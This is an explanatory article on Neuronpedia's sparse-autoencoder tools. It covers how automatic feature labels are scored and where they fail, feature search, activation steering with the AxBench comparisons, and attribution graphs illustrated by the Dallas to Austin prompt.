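When a test uses random text, the label that is too broad scores as high as the correct one and higher than the one that is too narrow. Most detection tests use random text, so a high score is weak evidence that a label is specific enough.

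Another way to score a label uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the embedding of a label with the embeddings of passages. The score is the chance that a passage that activates the feature is closer to the label than one that doesn't. This method doesn't need a language model as a judge, but it probably works better for features that respond to topics than for features that respond to spelling or punctuation.

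Neuronpedia's staff have also built embedding scores that compare a label with the natural language autoencoder's description of the same feature. Lin and Chanin say these work "okay". The scores measure whether the two descriptions agree, not whether either predicts the feature's activations. A third method turned the label into an activation and compared that activation with the feature's direction, but nearly every label got a very bad score.

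#### What scoring costs

Scoring usually costs more than labelling, because a fair test needs many passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which used GPT-4.1 on 540 features, writing the labels cost $5, and scoring them by detection and fuzzing, with 100 passages for each test, cost $45. That is about 1 cent per label and 8 cents per pair of scores. At those rates, a million features would cost roughly $9,000 to label and $83,000 to score.

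Cheaper models greatly reduce these costs. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that GPT-4o mini could label a million features for $160. Detection or fuzzing would add $125 for every five passages tested per feature, while simulation would add $4,700.

Few labels on the site have scores, and cost may be one reason. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked the first 1,200 features of a Gemma Scope source in layer 20 for stored fuzzing scores and found them for only 12. Chen found such scores in large numbers for only one SAE, at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

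#### A flaw in the fuzzing scores

Chen also found that a rule can do well on Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests without the label, just by counting highlighted tokens. In passages that activated the feature, the scoring program highlighted only the stronger activations, an average of 1.9 tokens. In the other passages, it highlighted as many tokens as had any activation in a typical active passage, an average of 3.6. On 500 features of the GPT-2 SAE, the counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The rule used information Chen supplied about how many tokens the program highlighted in inactive passages, but a version without it still reached about 0.90.

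This doesn't show that the language models used the clue. When Chen rebuilt the tests without it, the score from one of the two judges, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little by itself if a rule that ignores the label can beat it. Chen suggests always reporting the best such rule's score next to the label's score, and checking that the label's score drops sharply when the labels are shuffled among features. In one of Chen's simulation tests on new text, the average score was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

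Even a score that passes these checks rates only the label, and gives little evidence about whether the feature matters to the model. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on models with random weights got scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models.

### How good are the labels?

The most direct check of Neuronpedia's own labels gave poor results. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of the roughly 262,000 in a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top examples had no clear pattern. Of the other 45, the site's label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

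Most of these failures come from the features, since no label can be good if a feature's examples have nothing in common. But even when the examples did share a pattern, the label was wrong about half the time. The sample covers only one very wide SAE, so the share could be quite different for other SAEs. Good labels were more common among features with low index numbers, which this SAE's training method pushes to reconstruct the activations without the other features.

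#### Tests with people

Studies in which people use labels to predict activations report much higher figures. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and judged whether each feature would activate on a passage. Their average judgement was right for 27 of 30 passages. *SAEExplainer* reports a harder test, in which three people used a label to choose which of two similar texts activated the feature. With the best labelling method, they were right on an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, where guessing would give 25.

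These results are compatible with those of Meng and colleagues. The medical study drew its features from the 60 with the highest scores, and the best labels in the other study came from a model trained to write them. The two studies show that good labels exist and that people can use them, but not how common such labels are on Neuronpedia.

Other studies compare people with the language models that act as judges. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini used labels to predict activations for 30 features, and they agreed on 97.3% of the predictions. The resulting scores correlated less strongly, at 0.74, perhaps because most predictions were easy and the scores differed mainly on the hard ones. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were. With both the ratings and the automatic scores reduced to pass or fail,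 one researcher agreed with the automatic scores on 38 features and the other on 37.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a human test that did not use labels. People looked at a set of examples and tried to spot the one that did not activate a feature, which is easier if the feature has a clear pattern. Across 56 features, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.50 with detection scores, and 0.84 with a language model's accuracy on the same task.

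These studies suggest that language models can replace people quite well at applying a label to a text. The weaker points are the features themselves and the choice of texts to test them on. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's score can change a lot when the examples change.

#### Labels that are too broad

Meng and colleagues give examples of labels broader than the evidence. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but it consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever". Another is labeled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but it always activates most strongly on "lively", including in passages about debates and music. Someone searching the site for features about parties might choose that one by mistake.

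An accurate label can also fit many other features. McCann studied 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. The experts' notes on these features show some of the differences the label left out, such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages".

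McCann argues that automatic labels should be at least as bad, but has not tested this. The 82.1% figure may also be unusually high, because many of the labels concern the grammar of nouns and verbs, and features from such a narrow area will share labels. The problem is still real, because an ordinary detection score compares a feature only with random text, not with its closest neighbours. McCann proposes testing each label on texts that activate the feature but not a similar one, and on texts that activate only the similar one. With typical settings, this would take about 32 times as much work as a single detection score.

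#### Features with several meanings

Short labels also poorly describe anything that responds to several unrelated patterns. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to draft a description of a neuron, split it into separate conditions and group those by meaning. It found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

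These numbers are much higher than Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Part of the difference may come from the method, which starts with a draft that includes every plausible pattern. The study looked at neurons, so it matters most for the site's new neuron pages. SAE features should have fewer meanings, but some have several, like the one from the previous section that responds to 232 ambiguous words.

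#### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

Kim and colleagues built their system to separate these two kinds of failure. They took 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B from Neuronpedia, with two labels for each, and generated a third label with Llama 3.1 70B. If the examples share a pattern that all three labels miss, the problem is the labelling. If the examples have no pattern and the labels disagree, the feature itself is probably noisy. The system also compares pairs of similar features, because two features can each look clear but split one concept arbitrarily. For example, features 13143 and 13256 both activate on tokens that begin with "sta".

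Agreement between labels is only a rough guide to their accuracy, because different language models can make the same mistake, especially if they see similar examples. Kim and colleagues therefore also use scores and human inspection.

### One feature with two labels

Under each label, Neuronpedia shows the method and the language model that produced it. Users can request new labels, so some features have several. For example, feature 130263 in an SAE for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has two. The first is just "lens", which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote using a method called np_max-act. A user requested the second, which o4-mini wrote using the older OpenAI method. It describes "technical camera‐equipment terms", most strongly "lens", and mentions related words such as "aperture" and "focal".

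If the first label is right, the feature should activate on "lens" in a sentence about contact lenses or the human eye. If the second is right, it should activate on a sentence about a camera's aperture that never uses the word "lens". The promoted tokens favour the first label, since the top four are all forms of "lens" and none of the top ten is another camera term. But promoted tokens show the feature's effect on the output, not what activates it, so trying both sentences in the test box would be a better test.

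### What to check before relying on a label

A label is good enough for finding features that might be relevant. A researcher who plans to base a claim on one should do more:

1. See which method and model wrote the label. If it comes from an older method, request a new one and compare the two.
2. Read the examples, including weaker ones, before trusting the label. If they have no common pattern, choose another feature.
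3. Write new texts that should activate the feature according to the label, and others that are similar but shouldn't. For "stop" after "don't", the second group should include "bus stop" and "won't stop".
4. Look for other features with the same or a similar label, and check whether they activate on the same texts.
5. If there is a score, find out which test produced it and what inactive text the test used. A low fuzzing score with a high detection score often means that the label describes the topic but misses the specific tokens.
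6. If the claim is about what the feature makes the model do, change the feature's activation and look at the output. This applies especially to labels that begin with "say".

A researcher studying thousands of features can do these checks by hand on a random sample and report how many labels failed. Meng and colleagues instead used a language model to filter Neuronpedia's labels, keeping only those that were specific and consistent with the examples. They inspected 50 of the labels that passed and found them generally accurate.

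## How do users find a feature and test what it does?

A researcher usually starts with a concept, such as refusal or deception, and needs to find out which features represent it, if any. Neuronpedia users can search for features by comparing a query with the features' labels, or by running a text through the model and listing the features that become active. They can then test a candidate feature's effect on the model's writing by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs.

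### Searching the labels

Label search matches features by the meaning of their labels. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model converts the user's query into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, and the site returns the features whose labels have the most similar embeddings. In Neuronpedia's example, a search for "cat" also finds labels such as "feline", "tabby" and "animal". Users can search the whole site or only one release, model or source, as Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page shows.

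Suppose someone wants a feature for Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*. A search for the title could find a feature labelled "Victorian novels", even though the phrases share no words. It could also return labels about hope and ambition, so adding "novel by Charles Dickens" to the search would probably help.

The search compares the query only with labels, so it misses any feature whose label is wrong or missing. The errors Meng and colleagues found suggest that these could be a large share of the features. The search also returns the nearest labels even when none is close, so a list of loosely related results may mean that the SAE has no feature for the novel, or that it has one with a bad label.

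### Searching with a text

Inference search finds features by their activations on a text, without using labels. The user enters the text, and the site runs it through the model and the SAEs and lists the features with the highest activations. An older Neuronpedia guide demonstrates this on Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small with a sentence about *Great Expectations*, Pip and London society. By default, the search ranks features by their highest activation anywhere in the sentence. Users can also rank features by the sum of their activations on selected tokens, or limit the results to certain layers.

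In the guide, another search with the words "Great Expectations" selected returned, as its first result, a feature that activates on "Great". That feature would presumably also respond to "Great Britain", so it isn't what someone looking for a feature about the novel wants. A better approach would be to search with several sentences about the book, including some that mention only Pip or Miss Havisham, and look for features that appear every time.

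In April 2025 the site added a search that lists the top features for each token separately. By default it ranks features by how many tokens they are active on, and it covers only one source at a time. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, demonstrated the search on a passage about the Magna Carta. The first result was a feature labelled "historical references", active on 14 tokens.

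Features that activate on almost everything often clutter these results, and the marker that opens a text can have activations large enough to hide everything else. The site therefore lets users remove that marker and hide features above a chosen density, which is how often a feature activates. But a strict density limit also hides general features, which are active often for good reason. Lin had to raise the limit to find a feature for words that begin with "z" in a Matryoshka SAE, a type whose training is meant to reduce problems such as absorption. He then tested the feature on 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and it was active on all of them. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't miss words that begin with "z", but showing that it is specific to those words would require testing it on others.

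Like label search, inference search always returns something. The Gemma Scope SAE described earlier has an average of 77 active features per token, so a sentence of 30 tokens produces about 2,300 activations whether or not the SAE has a feature for the sentence's topic. Raw activations are also hard to compare across features, because an activation of 20 might be near the maximum for one feature and weak for another. Users can judge an activation by comparing it with the top examples on the feature's page.

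Neuronpedia saves the results of searches and steering so that users can share links to them. Users can also run both the whole-text and the token-by-token search through the API. For Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia accepts up to four texts of 256 tokens in one request.

### How steering works

The steering page shows two replies to each message, one from the ordinary model and one from the steered model. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide compares it to Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic used a feature to make its model Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. The default method, Simple Additive, uses this formula:

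x′ = x + s × v

Here x is the model's activations on a token, v is the feature's direction and s is the strength. A negative s subtracts the direction. The site offers two other methods. Orthogonal Decomp multiplies the part of x along v by s and leaves the rest unchanged. Projection Cap prevents the part along v from exceeding s, and the site's Assistant Axis tool uses this method.

The toy SAE from the first section shows how the methods differ. Its chemistry direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The token (3, 4, 2) has a chemistry activation of 5, and the token (0, 0, 2) contains only the law feature.

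| Method and strength | Chemistry and law (3, 4, 2) | Law only (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive, 5 | (6, 8, 2) | (3, 4, 2) |
| Simple Additive, −5 | (0, 0, 2) | (−3, −4, 2) |
| Orthogonal Decomp, 2 | (6, 8, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Orthogonal Decomp, 0 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Projection Cap, 3 | (1.8, 2.4, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

Of the three, only Simple Additive can introduce a concept that was absent. It works poorly for removing one, because a negative strength that exactly cancels the concept on one token pushes other tokens in the opposite direction. Orthogonal Decomp with a strength of 0 removes the concept's direction from every token without this side effect.

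Other settings control the length of the reply, the randomness of the output and whether to steer special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Users can fix the random seed to get the same output again. A "presence penalty" makes the model less likely to repeat tokens, which could hide repetition, one of the main signs that the strength is too high. Another setting multiplies all strengths. Neuronpedia's example request, for a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, has a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, for a total strength of 154.

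If the SAE has no feature for a concept, users can upload their own direction, such as one calculated from pairs of texts with and without the concept. The site gives the direction a page like a feature's. The site allows 240 steering requests an hour, and testing one feature at 14 strengths on ten prompts would use 140 of them.

#### What happens as the strength rises

At low steering strengths, the output barely changes. At higher strengths the concept begins to appear, and beyond that the text breaks down. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* with feature 8827 in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, which promotes forms of the word "hair". Given the prompt "She saw a", the model steered at a low strength wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it might have done anyway. At the best strength it wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and at a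 high strength it only repeated "hair".

The toy example suggests why too much strength does this. Later layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so a large addition makes everything else relatively smaller. On the token (3, 4, 2), the law component is 37% of the list's length. Adding chemistry at a strength of 5 reduces it to 20%, and a strength of 50 reduces it to under 4%. At that strength, the later layers receive almost pure chemistry at every token, with little information left about what the user asked.

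### What a successful steer shows

Successful steering shows that adding the direction, at that strength and in that layer, can cause the model to write about the concept. Top examples and labels can't provide this causal evidence.

It doesn't show what activates the feature. Arad and colleagues took activating texts from Neuronpedia and gave each feature an input score, the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among its 20 most promoted tokens. The "hair" feature scored 0, even though it works well for steering.

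Successful steering also doesn't show that the model uses the feature this way in ordinary text, where the feature's activation may never get close to the steering strength. A more direct test is to find text that naturally activates the feature, remove the feature from the model's computation, and see whether the output changes.

The effect may also come partly from other features with similar directions. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Steer* that if two directions have a cosine similarity of c, steering one with strength s also moves the activations by about s × c along the other. In the toy SAE, cats and chemistry have a similarity of 0.8, so steering chemistry by 5 adds 4 along the cats direction. Steering with a random direction of the same length, and then with a similar feature, would help show how specific the effect is.

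Failing to steer a model with a feature is only weak evidence that the feature's label is wrong. Feature 9508 in layer 8 activates strongly on "primary" and has forms of that word as its top output tokens, but Arad and colleagues could not use it to make the model write sensibly about anything primary. At a high steering strength, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". The feature seems to represent the current word, which later layers use to predict what usually follows. Steering with a "contact" feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B similarly made the model write "lenses".

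### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of SAE steering, compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler ways of finding a direction. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31), with 500 concepts for each layer taken from Neuronpedia's list of Gemma Scope labels.

One of AxBench's two tasks, concept detection, tests whether a method can distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher rating than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

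In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to bring in the concept. Another language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its results on five others.

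The methods that need training data used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o mini used the concept's label to write the examples that contain it, at less than $0.00006 each. The table shows each method's average over the four layers.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gives a language model written instructions | 0.929 | 0.894 |
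| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the model's weights | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts the average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the feature that has the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
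| SAE-A | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Finds the main direction of difference between random pairs of examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Finds the main direction of variation among examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Learns a direction that makes the example answers more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

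The result for full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts and the smaller model. Wu and colleagues also tried three other detection methods. Two based on gradients scored below 0.5, but a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, far above the SAE features. They note that it relies on statistical patterns in text written by language models, so the detection task may be easier than it would be on real text.

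SAEs scored very low on steering, with an average of 0.165. The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so at least 83% of the answers scored zero. Prompting did especially well on the larger model, scoring above 1.07 in both layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs.

Prompting, fine-tuning, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean outperformed SAEs at steering, but the other four ways of learning a direction did worse than SAEs. The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is therefore true of only some baselines for steering. DiffMean beat the SAE feature on only about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

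For every steering method, increasing the strength made the model worse at following instructions. Steering in the later layers made the concept appear more as the strength rose, while steering in the earlier layers made it appear more at first and then less.

#### How much of this is the labels' fault?

AxBench tests SAE features together with their labels, so a feature with the wrong label gets a low score because it represents something other than the named concept. DiffMean can still learn a direction for that concept, because GPT-4o mini can write good examples of it from the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect the labels, which they say often describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

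In the SAE-A results, choosing a feature with training data instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs often contained a much better detector for a concept than the feature labeled with it. But steering did not improve. A feature that detects a concept well may be a poor choice for making the model produce it.

Neuronpedia lets users browse and search "concepts" as an alternative to SAE features. According to Lin, the site added this to support AxBench, one of the releases it hosts. Wu and colleagues had used DiffMean and ReFT-r1 to train directions for about 16,000 concepts. Each direction starts from a description, whereas an SAE feature is labeled only after training. This approach avoids having to work out what a direction means, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to list.

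### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues thought AxBench had used many of the wrong features. They proposed an output score, which needs only one run of the model per feature. To compute it, they strongly amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the 20 tokens the feature should promote. The score is roughly the probability the model then gives to the highest-ranked of these tokens. The "hair" feature scored 0.81, and the "primary" feature 0.000005.

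Among 100 random features scored in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of both models tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. Someone looking for a feature to steer with should therefore usually start in the later layers, although a feature's top examples may be less helpful there.

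Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on the 9B model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

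They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they filtered any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain that part. Compared with their unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. It also dropped the rejected features' concepts from the average, while the LoRA figures cover all the concepts. The results show that the output score finds features that steer better, but not that SAEs nearly match LoRA on the same task.

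### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's labels altogether. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the tags that people had given the posts as possible labels. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They scored each pair of feature and tag by how well the predictions matched the real tags:

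score = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct predictions, FP is the number of posts that the feature wrongly matched to the tag, and FN is the number of tagged posts it missed. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, w is about 53 for a tag on 5% of posts, so the method strongly favours features that are rarely active on other subjects. They dropped tags with few posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

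Their steering method also differed from AxBench's main one. They clamped the feature, meaning that they set its activation to the same value on every token. If its natural activation is f and the chosen value is α, this is the same as:

x′ = x + (α − f) × v

A token that already contains the concept gets a smaller push than one that doesn't. For each feature, 20 values of α from 100 to 575 were tried on 20 instructions. The best value was chosen using some of the instructions and scored on the rest.

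On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA results, around 0.6, while 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in AxBench. Prompting still had the best overall scores, but the new features were almost as good at getting the concept into the answer. They scored lower overall mostly because they damaged the rest of the answer. For example, with a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept and zero for following the instruction. An "alcohol" feature worked better. The model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning to drink responsibly.

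Jørgensen and Hansen also tested which parts of their method mattered. Either removing the output score or switching to less sparse SAEs made only a modest difference. The features they selected steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels. This suggests that AxBench's low scores came partly from the choice of features, not only from bad labels.

#### What remains in dispute

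In all of these studies, prompting was the best of the tested ways to make a model write about a chosen subject. *AxBench* and the reply differ on how close SAE features can come to fine-tuning, partly because they tested different things. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and measured how well each method could steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen started with an SAE of about 131,000 features and looked for those that matched a popular tag. They showed that some SAE features steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may find that none of those features represents it. Their concepts were also simpler, which may be why prompting scored higher in their test than in *AxBench*.

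They say AxBench also differed by using one strength for all features. Wu and colleagues, however, report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this difference probably explains little of the gap.

It isn't clear how far the better results extend beyond Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for selecting features automatically, on two Llama models and ten goals, with 30 prompts per goal. Prompting produced more of the desired behaviour than Auto Steer, which also made the answers less coherent.

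The automatic judge is another weak point. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that had clearly shifted towards the intended concept but that the judge scored zero for it. One, for a "Spain" feature, was code with a Spanish comment and greeting. In a small trial, students rated answers somewhat more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge's scores favoured one steering method over another.

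Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They think it is more useful in research, for checking whether a label is right.

### Newer ways to choose features and strengths

Most selection methods rank features by how strongly their activity correlates with the desired behaviour and take the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found this suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. One reason may be splitting, where several features share a concept and the ranking may pick only some of them. The study found that features whose directions were close to that of a classifier trained on the behaviour steered about equally well, and proposes adding these neighbours to the selection. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) also chooses features by correlation, but steers with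 one feature in every layer at once.

Khan and colleagues tested whether a feature's direction could be used to predict how much strength it would need. For features related to refusal, they measured the lowest strength that raised the share of refused prompts by ten percentage points. Features generally needed less strength when their 50 nearest neighbours were more similar to them, with a rank correlation of −0.29 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 in layer 20 of the 9B model. This similarity could help researchers decide which features to try first, but it was almost useless for predicting the strength itself.

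Results also depended on the layer. In layer 20 of the 9B model, only 2 of 75 features failed to reach the target at any strength up to 20, compared with 46 of 100 in layer 36. So the advice to look in later layers does not always hold, at least for refusal and at these strengths.

Khan and colleagues suggest that features with many neighbours are easier to steer because steering them also moves the model along similar directions, some of which also encourage refusal. If so, the easiest features to steer may also be among the least specific. They did not measure side effects, so a researcher who picks features this way would still need to check what else changes.

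## How does the site trace the steps a model takes to an answer?

Search and steering mostly treat features separately, but a model's answer depends on many features acting on one another. Neuronpedia displays these interactions as attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and the model's choice of the next token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Each arrow, or edge, has a number that measures how much the node at its start directly raised or lowered the node at its end. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) introduced the method.

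### Building a graph

The method starts by replacing every MLP in the model with a transcoder, which uses a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder predicts only the output of its own layer's MLP. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder also reads from one layer, but it can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one.

A model with these replacements doesn't behave exactly like the original, because transcoders make errors that build up from layer to layer. With Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't raise this figure.

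To close the gap, the method adds an error term for each layer and token of the prompt. The error term is whatever the transcoder missed:

e = MLP(x) − x̂

If an MLP outputs (0, 1, 5) and the transcoder predicts (0, 1, 4), the error term is (0, 0, 1). Adding these terms makes the model's output on that prompt identical to the original's. In the graph, error terms are nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't trace where they came from.

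Attention and normalisation would still complicate the calculation. Each attention head computes an attention pattern, the weights that determine how much information it takes from each token. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before each block uses it. Both depend on the activations, so a change in one feature could change them too. The method therefore freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. The path from one feature's output to another's input then involves only addition and multiplication by constants, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its contribution.

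The edge from a source s to a target t is:

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and the weight wₛₜ is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. If only the residual stream connects two features, the weight is the dot product of the source's direction and the target's encoder weights. Otherwise, the weight also includes the contribution of every route through the frozen attention heads. Apart from constant offsets, the edges into a feature add up to its input, which the activation function then keeps or sets to zero.

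The table shows a tiny graph, with invented numbers, for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tokens and error terms have no activation, so the table gives only their edges.

| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | Texas feature | – | 4 | 80% |
| Errors | Texas feature | – | 1 | 20% |
| Token "capital" | Capital feature | – | 1.8 | 90% |
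| Errors | Capital feature | – | 0.2 | 10% |
| Texas feature | Output "Austin" | 5 × 1.2 | 6 | 60% |
| Capital feature | Output "Austin" | 2 × 1.5 | 3 | 30% |
| Errors | Output "Austin" | – | 1 | 10% |

The Texas feature's activation is the sum of its inputs, 4 + 1 = 5. Each unit of activation adds 1.2 to the score of "Austin", so the feature's edge to that output is 5 × 1.2 = 6.

#### Pruning and grouping

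Real graphs are far larger. Anthropic's transcoders have around a hundred active features per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The method therefore prunes the graph. By default it keeps the nodes with the most direct and indirect influence on the output, up to about 80% of the total influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues show how different thresholds change the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness, explained below, measures how much of the computation the remaining features account for.

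| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The user then reads the pages of the remaining features and groups similar ones into "supernodes". On another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues put the three together. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none produced all the groups they needed.

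Grouping nodes by hand is slow, and a user who already expects a certain path could choose groups that fit it. Later projects have tried to automate this step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) makes supernodes for Neuronpedia's graphs. *ADAG* (2026) groups the nodes and writes descriptions of the groups. Its experiments use the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so its graphs have no error nodes.

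### Replacement and completeness scores

Since November 2025, Neuronpedia has shown two scores for each graph and for any smaller graph a user makes from it. Both scores compare the influence of features and tokens with that of error nodes.

The calculation ignores the signs of the edges and uses each edge's share of its target's input, as in the last column of the invented example. A route's influence is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum of the influences of all its routes to the output. "Dallas" has an influence of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "capital" has 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The errors have a total influence of 0.1 + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.25.

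The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from the prompt's tokens and not from errors:

replacement = token influence / (token influence + error influence) = 0.75 / 1 = 0.75

The completeness score looks at each node's inputs separately. It is the average share of input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the influence of the node receiving it. The output itself has a weight of 1:

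completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.87

Completeness gives partial credit to routes that contain an error node. If an error node enters early in a long route, the replacement score excludes everything that follows from it, but completeness still counts the later steps as explained. On one of Anthropic's example prompts, graphs from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78 and 0.80, but replacement scores of 0.37 and 0.61.

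Pruned nodes count as errors, so removing the capital feature from the invented graph would reduce its replacement score to 0.48 and its completeness score to about 0.68. The scores will therefore fall if a user keeps only the features that fit a neat story. But they don't show whether the labels are correct or whether the original model works the same way as the version with transcoders.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

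Neuronpedia's usual example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, gives the hypothesis as:

Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin

He then tested it by steering groups of features from the graph page, which had just gained this option.

| Change | Model's answer |
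|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" features | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

All three results fit the hypothesis. Without the capital features, the model still names the state. Without the Texas features, it still names a state capital, but the capital is New York's. With California added, it gives California's capital. If steering had simply damaged the model, the answers would probably not have been wrong in such specific ways.

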